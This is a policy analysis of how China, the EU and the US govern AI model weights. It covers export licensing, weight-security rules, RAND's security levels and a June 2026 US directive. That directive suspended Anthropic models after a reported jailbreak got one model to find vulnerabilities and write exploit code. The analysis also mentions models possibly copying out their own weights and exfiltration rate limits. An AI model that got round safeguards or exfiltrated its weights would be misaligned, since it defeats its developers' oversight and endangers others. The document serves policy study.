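China's regulations on technology trade set out two stages for the ordinary licence. The exporter first applies for approval in principle, and the authorities have 30 working days to decide. The exporter may not begin substantive negotiations with the customer until it has that approval. Once the parties have signed a contract, the exporter applies for the licence itself, which can take another 15 working days. The two stages can therefore take nine weeks, not counting the negotiations. This delay may not matter much for a solar factory, but a customer who wants to install this autumn's best model could well choose another supplier.

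An automatic licence should be much faster, since MOFCOM says that exporters could "basically" file and export at once. For goods, Chinese trade law obliges the ministry to grant an automatic licence to anyone who applies, and the procedure serves to monitor trade. Akin notes that MOFCOM has not released all the details, so it is uncertain whether the same obligation would apply to model weights or whether the ministry could delay or refuse a licence for a particular model.

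The distinction between a developer's own cloud and a foreign-owned server will probably cause the most trouble. MOFCOM offers automatic licences to companies that deploy a model on their own cloud abroad, or that build and operate their own computing centres there. A Chinese developer that rents machines from Amazon in Frankfurt does neither, at least on a literal reading, even though it may fully control their software. MOFCOM could reasonably ask for more scrutiny of rented machines, because the owner of the hardware has physical access to the weights. But many companies expand abroad by renting, and the draft would give them a reason to build their own data centres at a time when US chip rules are making those centres harder to equip.

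Open release creates the same anomaly as it did under the US control. The developer would need an ordinary licence to deliver its model to one bank in Jakarta. But it could instead publish the weights under an automatic licence, and the bank could download them the next day, when they would be in the public domain and outside the control. Unlike the US rule, the draft would at least give MOFCOM advance notice of the release. MOFCOM may also be content with this result, since it says it wants to encourage open source. The public-domain exclusion would cover only what the developer had published. Moonshot, for example, has released the weights of Kimi K3 but would still need a licence to export its unpublished training code.

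API access from China is the simplest case, because the customer receives only answers. But JT&N caution that a company could export controlled technology by supplying model files or technical documents along with the service. MOFCOM's assurance about APIs covers only restricted models, not banned ones. If a foreigner's query to a restricted model exports no technology, a query to a model trained on core data shouldn't either. But Akin summarise the ban as applying to such models "provided as services", so it is worth clarifying whether the ban covers API access.

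Lightweight versions have no detailed definition yet. A compressed copy of the 3-trillion-parameter model, stored at 4 bits per parameter, would still take up 1.5 terabytes and could hardly count as lightweight. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on the large model's answers, and small enough to run on a laptop, would probably count. Developers would have to guess about the wide range of models in between.

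Most of these distinctions do not depend on the customer's country, but MOFCOM promises additional support for exports that members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China initiated, need for joint work. The organization's membership could become a list of preferred destinations, though MOFCOM says the revision is not aimed at any particular country.

### Selling the company instead of the model

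A foreign company can also acquire a model by buying its developer. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, a start-up that had developed AI agents in China before moving to Singapore. According to ChinaTalk, MOFCOM reviewed the deal, and then China's main planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, led a security review that ended with the sale being reversed.

China used its powers over investment against Manus. Announcement 48 adds a second basis for controlling foreign takeovers, because companies must now register when the owner or actual controller of a listed technology in China becomes a foreign entity. As MOFCOM explains them, the rules for deploying models depend on whether technology leaves the country, but the registration requirement applies even if it stays. If an American company bought a Beijing developer, the sale would have to be registered even if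 the weights stayed on the same servers.

ChinaTalk argues that this effectively codifies the Manus case, so that similar deals would need an export licence and a company could not avoid this by moving abroad first. The claim about licences is plausible for the final catalogue, but for now the duty is only to register, and it applies only to listed technology. Whether the technology of a company like Manus is listed would probably depend on the draft's entries for agents, which set requirements such as how deeply an agent can carry out a task and how often it succeeds. A foreign buyer of a start-up whose agent does not meet those requirements might not need a licence.

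The rule refers to technology in China, so a start-up that has already moved its code and staff to Singapore could argue that it has none left there. But the move itself would now require registration if the Chinese company transferred or licensed listed technology to a Singaporean one, and under the final catalogue it might require a licence. Beijing could therefore stop a company like Manus before it left. The new rules may come too late for a company that had completed its move by 16 October 2026, and the government would again have to rely on a security review.

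National Law Review's *China's Proposed Biopharma and AI Technology Export Controls* (2026) lists minority investments among the open questions. For example, a foreign fund with 15% of the shares and a veto over the budget might or might not count as an "actual controller". Until MOFCOM explains the term, cautious investors will probably register or ask for fewer rights.

### Closing the open models or gaining the power to close them

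Many developers outside China build on its open-weight models, so the draft raised fears that Beijing was about to cut them off. Reuters had already reported in July that MOFCOM had led meetings with Chinese developers about limiting foreign access to their most advanced models, including open ones. The companies reportedly included Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai. Reuters relied on three unnamed people, two of whom said that the scope was still under discussion and that limits might apply only to future models. Stanford researcher Graham Webster called the report suggestive but not conclusive in Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* (2026). He proposed watching for developers that stopped publishing their best models and for open models with government-required limits.

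Ding and Anderson write in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* (2026) that both signs had arguably appeared by mid-November. Alibaba had released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. Tencent had reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Moonshot had done something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro.

It is unclear how much of this the government caused. Alibaba had already kept a top model closed by April, apparently for business reasons. Z.ai carried out security reviews before it published GLM-5.3 in August, two months before the draft. Developers also have their own reasons to worry about misuse. In October, researchers at the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organisations in 14 countries.

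However, the cuts to cyber functions fit the draft fairly well. An automatic licence is available only for restricted technologies, so a developer that wants to publish a general-purpose model has a strong reason to keep it well outside the proposed ban on malicious-code tools.

The other reading is that Beijing is acquiring a power it does not yet intend to use. *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (Thorbecke, 2026) argues that Beijing is not shutting off the outflow now "but is making clear that it can." The text of the proposal mostly supports this reading. MOFCOM could have required an ordinary licence for open releases if it wanted to stop them, but it named them among the exports that would get automatic licences. It also excluded everything already public, and it apparently let DeepSeek and MiniMax go ahead within days.

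The draft has a precedent in 2020, when China added algorithms to the catalogue after the first Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless its Chinese owner sold the US business. TikTok continued to operate abroad, but a sale that included a listed algorithm would have needed Beijing's approval. Analysts quoted in the press tend to see the new draft similarly. Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told the Associated Press that it could be a response to Western sovereignty requirements on key technologies (*China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks*, Boston 25 News, 2026). The Chinese experts in Global Times call it a routine update for a country that now exports technology as well as importing it.

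The present evidence better supports the second reading, but even an unused power to refuse licences can change what developers do. A company that expects trouble over its next model might keep the weights closed without being told to, and outsiders could not easily tell that decision from a commercial one. ChinaTalk points to an opposite incentive for developers to rush out large open models before the catalogue is final, because weights that are already public would be exempt.

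Foreign businesses that have downloaded Kimi K3 can keep running it whatever MOFCOM decides. But they could lose access to future versions, which they may need for better performance and security fixes. Shivam describes this uncertainty for Indian companies that rely on DeepSeek and Qwen. If later versions were not released openly, those companies could keep training the old weights themselves, switch to another open model, or pay for API access to the new version.

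## Protecting stored weights from theft and deciding on open release

Export licences apply to developers that choose to send weights abroad, but they don't stop an intruder from copying the file or an employee from leaving with it. The EU requires providers of the most capable models to guard against theft, while California mainly requires large developers to disclose how they do so. Publishing the weights makes this protection pointless, so developers have to decide whether a model is safe to release while they still control every copy.

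### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5 (Art. 51 — 56)*, requires the provider of a systemic-risk model to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. A model is presumed to pose systemic risk if it was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP. A provider that rents its servers still has this duty, even though another company owns the building and decides who enters it, so the provider presumably has to obtain the protection by contract. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers followed a year later, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

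The Act leaves "adequate" undefined. Providers can demonstrate compliance by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice or by other appropriate means. The Code's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published by the European Commission, requires a signatory to first set a "Security Goal" that names the attackers its defences should withstand. These must include outsiders who do not work for a state, insiders, and any other attackers the signatory should expect given what its model can do. The list does not mention foreign intelligence services. A company whose model excels at cyberattacks would struggle to justify leaving them out, but other companies might argue that the wording does not require them to include such services.

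The signatory must then protect every copy of the unreleased weights. It keeps a register of the devices and locations that hold copies, and sets up alerts for when weights are copied to devices it does not manage. It encrypts the weights in storage and in transit, and decrypts them only into memory that does not retain data. Where appropriate, it also uses confidential computing, in which the processor shields data from the rest of the machine while working on it. Only explicitly authorised people and software can access the weights, and the signatory reviews their authorisations at least every six months.

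To guard against insiders, the Code calls for background checks on anyone who might get access to unreleased weights, and for training in how to recognise and report threats. It also treats the model itself as a possible insider, so signatories must run models in isolated environments so that they cannot copy out their own weights.

The provisions on independent testing are weaker than those on access. Signatories commit to regular external security reviews, but only "if internal expertise is inadequate", so a company that trusts its own security team can apparently skip them. It must still arrange test attacks on its own systems, pay outsiders who report flaws, and test the integrity of its staff. It may replace most of the listed measures with others that meet the same objective, but must justify the change in its report to the AI Office.

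A model is exempt from the whole commitment if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. This resembles the repealed US control, under which a strong open release could free closed models from the licence requirement. If a Chinese company releases a downloadable model that is better than a French company's closed one, the French company no longer has to follow the Code's security measures for its model. It still has its duty under Article 55, which a voluntary code cannot remove, but it could reasonably argue that fairly light protection is adequate for such a model.

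"Inferior" is ambiguous in the same way as the US test. A closed model might be worse than the best open one at nearly everything but much better at designing pathogens, and comparing the two by average benchmark score would exempt it. Under the Code, signatories are to interpret its measures in light of systemic risk. This suggests comparing dangerous capabilities separately, which seems the only sensible reading.

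### RAND's five security levels

The Code names one piece of guidance that signatories can use to explain their security, *Securing AI Model Weights* by the US research organisation RAND (2024). RAND interviewed about 30 experts and identified 38 ways to steal weights, from exploiting outdated software to bribing staff and seizing a building by force. It defined five security levels, each by the attackers it should usually stop. The resources in the table come from RAND's definitions, which *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reprints.

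| Level | Attack it is meant to stop | Upper limit of the attacker's resources, roughly |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| SL2 | Opportunistic attacks by professionals | One skilled person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; insiders have less money but already have access |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, one year, $10 million |
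| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, $1 billion |

Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. SL1 and SL2 are mostly good commercial practice, such as installing software updates promptly and keeping weights on servers instead of laptops. SL2 does not cover insiders, although RAND considers them one of the biggest risks at that level. At SL3, staff can use the weights only through software that makes copying difficult, and an attacker has to defeat two independent layers of security. SL4 requires four layers and SL5 requires eight. At SL5, the developer also keeps all weights not in production use on a network with no outside connection. RAND wrote in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

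The Code's minimum goal of stopping non-state outsiders and insiders is closest to RAND's SL3, although some of the Code's measures, such as confidential computing, appear only at SL4. By RAND's definitions, SL3 does not reliably protect a developer from a standard operation by a leading intelligence agency, and the top cyber powers can each carry out more than 100 of those a year. SL3 therefore falls seriously short if the aim is to keep a model from a rival state.

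Little public evidence shows which security levels developers have reached. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker estimated that most frontier developers were just finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, with a few perhaps starting on SL4. The speaker stressed that companies do not state this publicly.

RAND's experts largely agreed about security levels SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some said a developer could not secure its weights without cutting that number to the low tens.

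Another dispute was over limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. At one megabyte per second, copying the 2.4-terabyte model from the earlier example would take 28 days, which gives a security team time to notice. That rate is enough to send text answers to about 2,500 users at once, at 400 bytes per second each. A service with millions of simultaneous users would need a connection at least several hundred times faster, and a thief with full use of it could copy the model within a couple of hours. The limit is therefore much more useful for a model in internal testing than for a popular chatbot, unless the developer splits the chatbot's traffic among many separately limited machines.

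Protecting a model's weights does not protect the methods used to train it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a developer can keep its weights in one place, but its training methods are spread across code, documents and employees' memories. A rival could learn a valuable method from a short conversation. It would still need data and computing power to use the method, whereas a thief with the weights can run the model immediately.

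### US disclosure laws and Chinese network law

US developers have largely chosen their own security standards. In 2023, Anthropic and OpenAI published frameworks in which they promised stronger safeguards as models become more capable. RAND reviewed such frameworks in 2024 and found that they did not yet include concrete security plans. The repealed diffusion rule set standards for facilities storing weights under its main licence exception, but BIS never enforced them.

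California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, makes part of this voluntary practice compulsory. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations and places extra duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. According to the unofficial text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the higher-revenue developers must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how they secure unreleased weights against theft or tampering by outsiders and staff. They must also comply with the framework, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The maximum penalty for one violation is about 0.2% of annual revenue for a company just above the $500 million threshold.

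The law does not require any particular level of security. A developer that promises SL4 but reaches only SL3 might violate its framework, while one that promises SL2 and meets it does not. This gives companies a reason to promise little, although customers and investors may push them to promise more. Developers may also redact details to protect their security. This is reasonable, because a full description would help a thief, but it makes the promises harder for outsiders to judge. An earlier version of the bill would have required independent audits from 2030. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists these audits among the provisions that legislators removed to address opposition.

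SB 53 also has a gap in its reporting rules. Developers must report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied an unreleased model and only studied it, the developer would apparently not have to tell California, even though the authorities would most need to know before anyone misused the model.

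New York's legislature went further in 2025 with the first version of its RAISE Act. According to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), an advocacy paper from Americans for Responsible Innovation, that version required companies to have reasonable cybersecurity protections and to avoid releasing models that pose unreasonable catastrophic risks. Under such a duty, New York could act against a company with weak security even if the company had honestly disclosed the weakness. New York later amended the Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the paper is not a reliable guide to the final duties.

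The Chinese controls described so far concern where weights go. Their storage is covered at least by China's general Cybersecurity Law, which requires companies to protect their networks against intrusion and data leaks. A weights file might also count as "important data", and so fall under stricter storage rules, if its theft could endanger national security. Theft matters less for many Chinese models, however, because their developers give the weights away. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a blog post by multipliercg, describes most of the frontier Chinese models known to its author as completely open-weight. Secure storage still matters before release, and for models that companies such as Alibaba have decided to keep closed.

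### What the EU requires of open models

The AI Act exempts some open-source models from paperwork. A model qualifies only if its developer releases it under a free licence that lets anyone use, modify and share it, and publishes the weights along with information on the model's architecture and use. An open-weight model whose licence bans certain users or businesses might not qualify.

Article 53 exempts the developer of a qualifying model from preparing technical documentation for the authorities and information for companies that build on the model. The developer still needs a policy on EU copyright law and a public summary of the training content (Hogan Lovells, *Obligations of providers of general-purpose AI models*, 2024). If the developer is outside the EU, Article 54 also exempts it from appointing a representative there.

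None of this relief applies to systemic-risk models. A developer in Hangzhou that publishes a model trained with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and places it on the EU market must prepare both sets of documentation and appoint a representative in the EU. It must also notify the Commission, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the weights. If it follows the Code, the security measures end when it publishes the weights.

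The duty to reduce risk will probably constrain open developers much more than the paperwork does. Under the Code, a signatory may release a model only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable, and its safeguards must suit the way it distributes the model. A provider that hosts its model can block dangerous requests and train the model to refuse them, but anyone who can download a model's weights can undo both. An open developer therefore has to rely more on safeguards that still work once the weights are downloaded, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. If those are not enough, the Code could allow the developer to host the model but not to release its weights.

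### The case for and against open release

Open weights let outside researchers examine a model's internal workings and retrain it without the developer's permission. Researchers can also repeat one another's tests on a version that nobody will change or withdraw. Most of this work is impossible for researchers who can only access a hosted model. Even with open weights, scrutiny is limited because most open-weight developers do not publish the training data, and nobody can read a model's behaviour directly from its billions of weights.

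Openness also makes users less dependent on a supplier. An order like the June 2026 directive cannot reach a model that users run on their own servers. A hospital can run an open model without sending patient records to another company, though it still needs suitable hardware and someone else to provide improved versions. For organisations outside the United States and China, this independence is probably the best reason to favour open models.

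The main objection to open release is that it is irreversible. If researchers discover six months after release that a hosted model can help someone make a biological weapon, its provider can change the model or shut it down, but the publisher of an open model can only warn people. RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing press reports on models from Meta in 2023 and Mistral in 2024. Neither leak led to a known catastrophe, but those models were far less capable than today's, so this is not very reassuring.

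Defenders of openness can reply that one more release adds little risk if a similar model is already available. This is a good argument for models well behind the best open one, but it does not justify being the first to publish a dangerous capability. It can also mislead when developers apply it repeatedly, because ten releases, each slightly more capable than the last, may add up to a large increase in capability that nobody decided to accept.

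How much an open release adds also depends on how far open models trail closed ones. Training compute gives a rough idea. The largest Chinese training runs, many of them for open models, had used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP by October 2026, on the Epoch AI estimates cited earlier. With that budget, a developer would need methods five times as efficient to match a closed model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, a fivefold gain would take

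log₂(5) × 8 ≈ 19 months

The real lag is probably shorter, because open developers can train on closed models' answers and increase their own compute. In January 2024, according to a press report that RAND cites, the leaked Mistral model was nearing the performance of GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about ten months earlier. For a release decision, how far open models trail in a particular dangerous skill matters more than the average lag, and neither figure measures that.

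The Code's list of possible safeguards includes a compromise, in which the developer offers a model through an API first and publishes the weights later. The developer can then watch for misuse while it can still withdraw the model, and defenders get time to fix the software flaws that the model finds. This postpones the benefits of openness, but usually by months. The API period also doesn't show how dangerous the model could become if retrained, because API users cannot freely retrain it. The developer would have to test that itself before publishing the weights.

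## US orders on who may use a hosted model

A developer can withdraw a hosted model at any time, so a government can order it to do so. The US government did this in its June 2026 directive to Anthropic. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes the directive as the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model on national security grounds.

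### The June 2026 directive

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). Fable 5, the public version, had classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor a conversation and block requests that appear to ask for help with a cyberattack. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to trusted members of Project Glasswing, a programme for organisations that use these models to find and fix flaws in software.

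On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which BIS uses to tell a single company that it needs a licence for specific exports. The letter required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national, including those it employed, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had roughly 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). PYMNTS ran the headline *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models*. Anthropic shut off both models for every customer and left its older ones, such as Claude Opus 4.8, running.

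The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets around its safeguards. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that researchers at Amazon had found one for Fable 5, and that Amazon's chief executive told officials about it. With the right prompts, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. If the jailbreak had unlocked all of the model's capabilities, anyone with a Fable 5 account would in effect have had access to Mythos 5.

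Anthropic replied that the method did not do this. It gave the same tasks to weaker models, and several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried could reproduce the exploit. This is a good answer if it is accurate, because a jailbreak that gives attackers only what they can get elsewhere is hardly a reason to shut down a product. But Anthropic was testing its own model, and outsiders cannot easily check the result without the Amazon report.

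Anthropic nevertheless trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but rejects harmless coding requests more often. The company also says the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

On 26 June Lutnick dropped the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations named in an annex to his letter and for the foreign-national employees of those organisations and of Anthropic. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic described the organisations as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure. The letter did not mention Fable 5, so for the next four days the named organisations could use Mythos 5, but nobody outside Anthropic could use Fable 5, which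 had more safeguards.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to general use the next day. In exchange Anthropic gave several undertakings. Lutnick's letter, which Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* relays from Reuters, says that Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for these and future models. Anthropic's own list is more specific:

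- It will give designated agencies early access to models that materially advance national-security capabilities, and to their safeguards, for testing before broad release.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and share the safeguards it builds in response.
- It will provide staff and computing power for joint research and government testing.
- It will work towards a shared, voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry.

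These undertakings go well beyond fixing one jailbreak. Ten days before the directive, Executive Order 14409 had set up a voluntary process for developers to cooperate with the government on new models. Anthropic's commitments may still be formally voluntary, and the company says many of them continue existing work, but it made them while its two most advanced models were under an export ban. Spencer Fane calls the outcome a ceasefire. It has held so far in one respect, since Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* announces that a successor to Fable 5 is on general sale.

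### How a rule about nationality became a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic says it shut out everyone because it had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. A provider usually knows a customer's email address, payment details and approximate location, but these don't show citizenship. The directive barred a Canadian on a work visa in Seattle from using Fable 5 but allowed an American on holiday in Lisbon to use it. Checking passports would not have shown who was eligible in every case, because a Canadian with a green card was exempt.

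Many people reach a model through another company's software, which connects to it by API, and they are harder to check than people who log in directly. A software company in Chicago might build Fable 5 into a help-desk tool and sell it to a hospital, where a nurse on a temporary visa types in a question. Anthropic would see only a request from the Chicago company. To comply, Anthropic would have needed that company to make the hospital check the nationality of every staff member who used the tool.

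Greenberg Traurig warns that the same problem affects coding environments, internal tools and autonomous agents that send prompts to a model no one chose, particularly if the software automatically adopts the newest version. A company could violate the rule if a foreign contractor used a program without knowing it contained Fable 5. Anthropic also had to screen its own workforce, presumably including people who maintained the model or its safeguards.

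An imperfect check for foreign users would not have helped much. If Fable 5 had a million foreign users and a check caught 99% of them, 10,000 would have remained, and each could have put Anthropic in breach. Anthropic had 90 minutes to act, so a complete shutdown was the safe choice, though it might have been able to keep the service on for a few large American customers that could vouch for their staff. Reddie notes that a general shutdown may also have served a political purpose. By affecting American businesses, it gave more people a reason to complain.

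The letter of 26 June let foreign employees of the listed organisations use Mythos 5. This made compliance far easier, because Anthropic no longer had to know a user's nationality, only which organisation the user worked for. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which organisations go on the list.

### The legal grounds and the missing evidence

Bloomberg published the text of the 12 June letter on 16 June. According to Mayer Brown, the letter cites two legal grounds. The first is the Export Control Reform Act, the statute behind the US export rules, which lets Commerce set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The second is § 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS require a licence where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia.

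The military-intelligence provision only partly fits the facts. A model that finds unknown software flaws would interest a foreign intelligence service, but the provision concerns particular countries, and the letter also applied to Canadians and Norwegians. Defenders of the directive could answer that spies do not open accounts in their own names, so blocking China alone would achieve little, but spies can also pose as Americans, whom the directive did not restrict. Loveless, in *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, gives a more practical defence: if officials think a jailbreak has given foreigners dangerous capabilities, it is cautious to stop access first and debate the technical merits later. That could justify a few days' suspension on thin evidence, but it is a weaker argument for continuing into the third week.

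Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. Anthropic said on 12 June that it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. Six days later two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick. In their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked for the technical evaluations behind the decision and the names of those who had prepared them. They asked whether Commerce had tested other models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard, and whether officials had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first. They also asked whether Commerce had followed the statute's interagency and public-notice process, and what criteria it would use to lift the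 controls.

They requested answers by 26 June. The public accounts of how the dispute ended include neither the evaluations nor the criteria, so another developer still cannot tell what would lead to a similar letter. According to Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026), the legal scholar Alan Rozenshtein's view of the episode is that the US government has enormous power over frontier models and no coherent legal framework for using it.

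Anthropic has proposed a standard with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. It would score a jailbreak on how much capability it adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily people can find it. Anthropic says the Amazon jailbreak would score very low on added capability.

### Does a query export anything?

When a user in Toronto sends a question to a model in Virginia, the provider might be exporting the model, knowledge of how it works, or the answer.

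The model stays in Virginia, and even the unenforced licence requirement for weights did not cover API access.

Knowledge of the model's workings could be exported by a "release", but only if the user actually learns something controlled. BIS explained in 2016 that seeing an item briefly is not necessarily a release and that merely potential access is not one either, according to Harvard Law Review. Someone who chats with Fable 5 sees no weights, source code or architecture. Industry had also long relied on BIS's advice that remote use of software is not in itself an export. Mayer Brown add that a bill then before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked it. (This last point is fairly weak, since legislators also pass laws to remove doubt.)

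Commerce could reply that a user can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. Anthropic itself has accused DeepSeek and other foreign developers of doing this. The Harvard essay compares distillation to reverse-engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, but giving a foreigner in the United States that runnable version is still not a deemed export under US law. Distillation also takes far more queries than a normal customer sends, so it would be a reason to restrict bulk users, but it doesn't show that the nurse at the hospital received an export.

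The answers are a better candidate for an export because they cross the border. Under the EAR, "technology" includes information required to develop, produce or use a controlled item. If a model gave detailed instructions for making such an item, sending them to Toronto would probably be an export, as it would be if an engineer had emailed them. Rozenshtein has raised this possibility. This reading could support a licence requirement for certain kinds of answer, but most answers contain no such information, and Commerce controlled the models as a whole without naming any item that their answers would help to make. Commerce would also have been controlling answers that did not exist yet, which again looks like potential access.

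Anthropic might also have invoked an exception for software that is already widely disseminated, but this would have fit poorly with its best argument, that letting people use a model does not hand it over to them. If that is right, opening a model to the public does not disseminate it either. In any case, Mythos 5 was never open to the public.

The government's legal case therefore looks weak under the rules as they stood in June. Legion LegalTech, a litigation technology start-up, made similar arguments in a suit filed in Washington on 23 June, which asked the court to restore its access to Fable 5 and so save its business (Mealey's, *Legal Tech Company Wants Access To Anthropic's Top-Line AI Restored*, 2026). Commerce lifted the controls a week later, and no ruling on the question seems to be public.

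BIS could strengthen its position by writing a general rule. Mayer Brown suggests using 0Y521, a holding category on the control list, to set out the technical features that concern the government. Developers would then know which models are controlled, but it would still be unclear whether querying a hosted model counts as exporting it. BIS's November rule on rented computing power avoids that question by attaching its licence requirement to the chips, and China's draft catalogue does so by leaving hosted access outside its licensing system.

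### GPT-5.6 and the choice of customers

While Fable 5 was offline, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small number of government-approved partners (Gold, in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). OpenAI had shown the government what the model could do before launch. On 26 June, the day of Lutnick's letter on trusted partners, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a small group whose participation it had "shared with the government". It called this a short-term step and expected to offer the model more broadly within weeks.

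OpenAI agreed to the limits but said it did not think this kind of access process "should become the long-term default". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that extensive safety testing was not a bad idea, but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers".

Altman's distinction is useful because testing can show that a model is dangerous, but not which companies should have it. If officials choose, a hospital network with a large lobbying office may get the best defensive tool months before a small one that needs it just as much, and a developer's revenue depends partly on its relations with the administration. But somebody has to choose if a model is too risky for general release, and Anthropic had already been choosing Mythos users by itself since April. Officials probably know more than a developer does about threats to power grids and banks. They could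 make lobbying and political ties matter less by publishing their criteria and letting any organisation apply.

As far as is known, OpenAI received a request, not an "is informed" letter. It could presumably have refused, although Commerce had shown two weeks earlier that it could restrict access to a developer's newest models. A request also gives outsiders less to challenge in court than the directive did.

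### Developers' own bans on Chinese customers

American developers restricted foreign users before the government did. OpenAI did not offer its services in China, and in July 2024 it began blocking API traffic from there and from other places it did not serve. Microsoft said at the time that eligible Chinese customers could still use OpenAI's models through its cloud.

A block based on location does not affect a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore. In September 2025 Anthropic therefore extended its ban to organisations controlled by companies from unsupported countries such as China, wherever those organisations operate. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned by such companies, directly or indirectly. Indirect ownership can be hard to measure. If a Beijing company owns 60% of a holding company that owns 80% of a start-up, it controls both but owns only 48% of the start-up.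 Anthropic's broader wording about control would probably still cover the start-up.

Anthropic's ban on companies and the June directive affected different people. A Chinese citizen working for a Canadian bank in Toronto could use Claude under Anthropic's policy, but could not use Fable 5 under the directive. The directive did not bar an American employee of a Chinese-owned firm in California, but Anthropic's policy excluded the firm. Checking who owns a customer is more practical than checking every user's citizenship, and it more closely matches the concern about Chinese companies and the state behind them.

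But these bans are terms of service, which a developer can relax when it wants more customers. Users can also evade them. Anthropic's complaints that DeepSeek distilled its models imply that people working for a Chinese developer queried those models in bulk.

### European access to Mythos-class models

European governments wanted access to Mythos, and Washington wanted to restrict it, because the model can find security flaws in computer systems. An agency that runs it against its own systems can repair the flaws before an attacker finds them. When Anthropic previewed Mythos in April 2026, it gave access mainly to American companies. The only known user outside the United States was the British government, whose AI Security Institute had tested the model before launch, according to Mediafax's *Anthropic oferă UE acces la Mythos*.

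The European Commission lobbied for access and sent officials to San Francisco to negotiate. In late May Anthropic offered the model to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides still had to settle the terms, including how much access Anthropic would have to European systems while ENISA used the model. This was difficult for ENISA because an agency that uses a hosted model to look for weaknesses in its networks may reveal those weaknesses to the model's provider.

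The June directive then barred all foreign users. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that foreign institutions' access remained unresolved even after Washington eased the restrictions. BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l'UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) recounts that the episode revived a debate in Europe about dependence on American AI and the risk of a US "kill switch". Negotiating good terms with Anthropic was not enough for a European ministry if a letter from Washington could suspend them within hours.

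The Commission confirmed on 10 September that ENISA had received Mythos 5 and was testing it. ENISA already had OpenAI's most advanced models and could compare Mythos 5 with GPT-6 Astra. BDM linked the access to Article 55 of the AI Act, but that article sets out what providers of systemic-risk models must do. The Commission attributed the access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic. The EU therefore seems to have obtained the model by agreement rather than by using a legal power to demand it.

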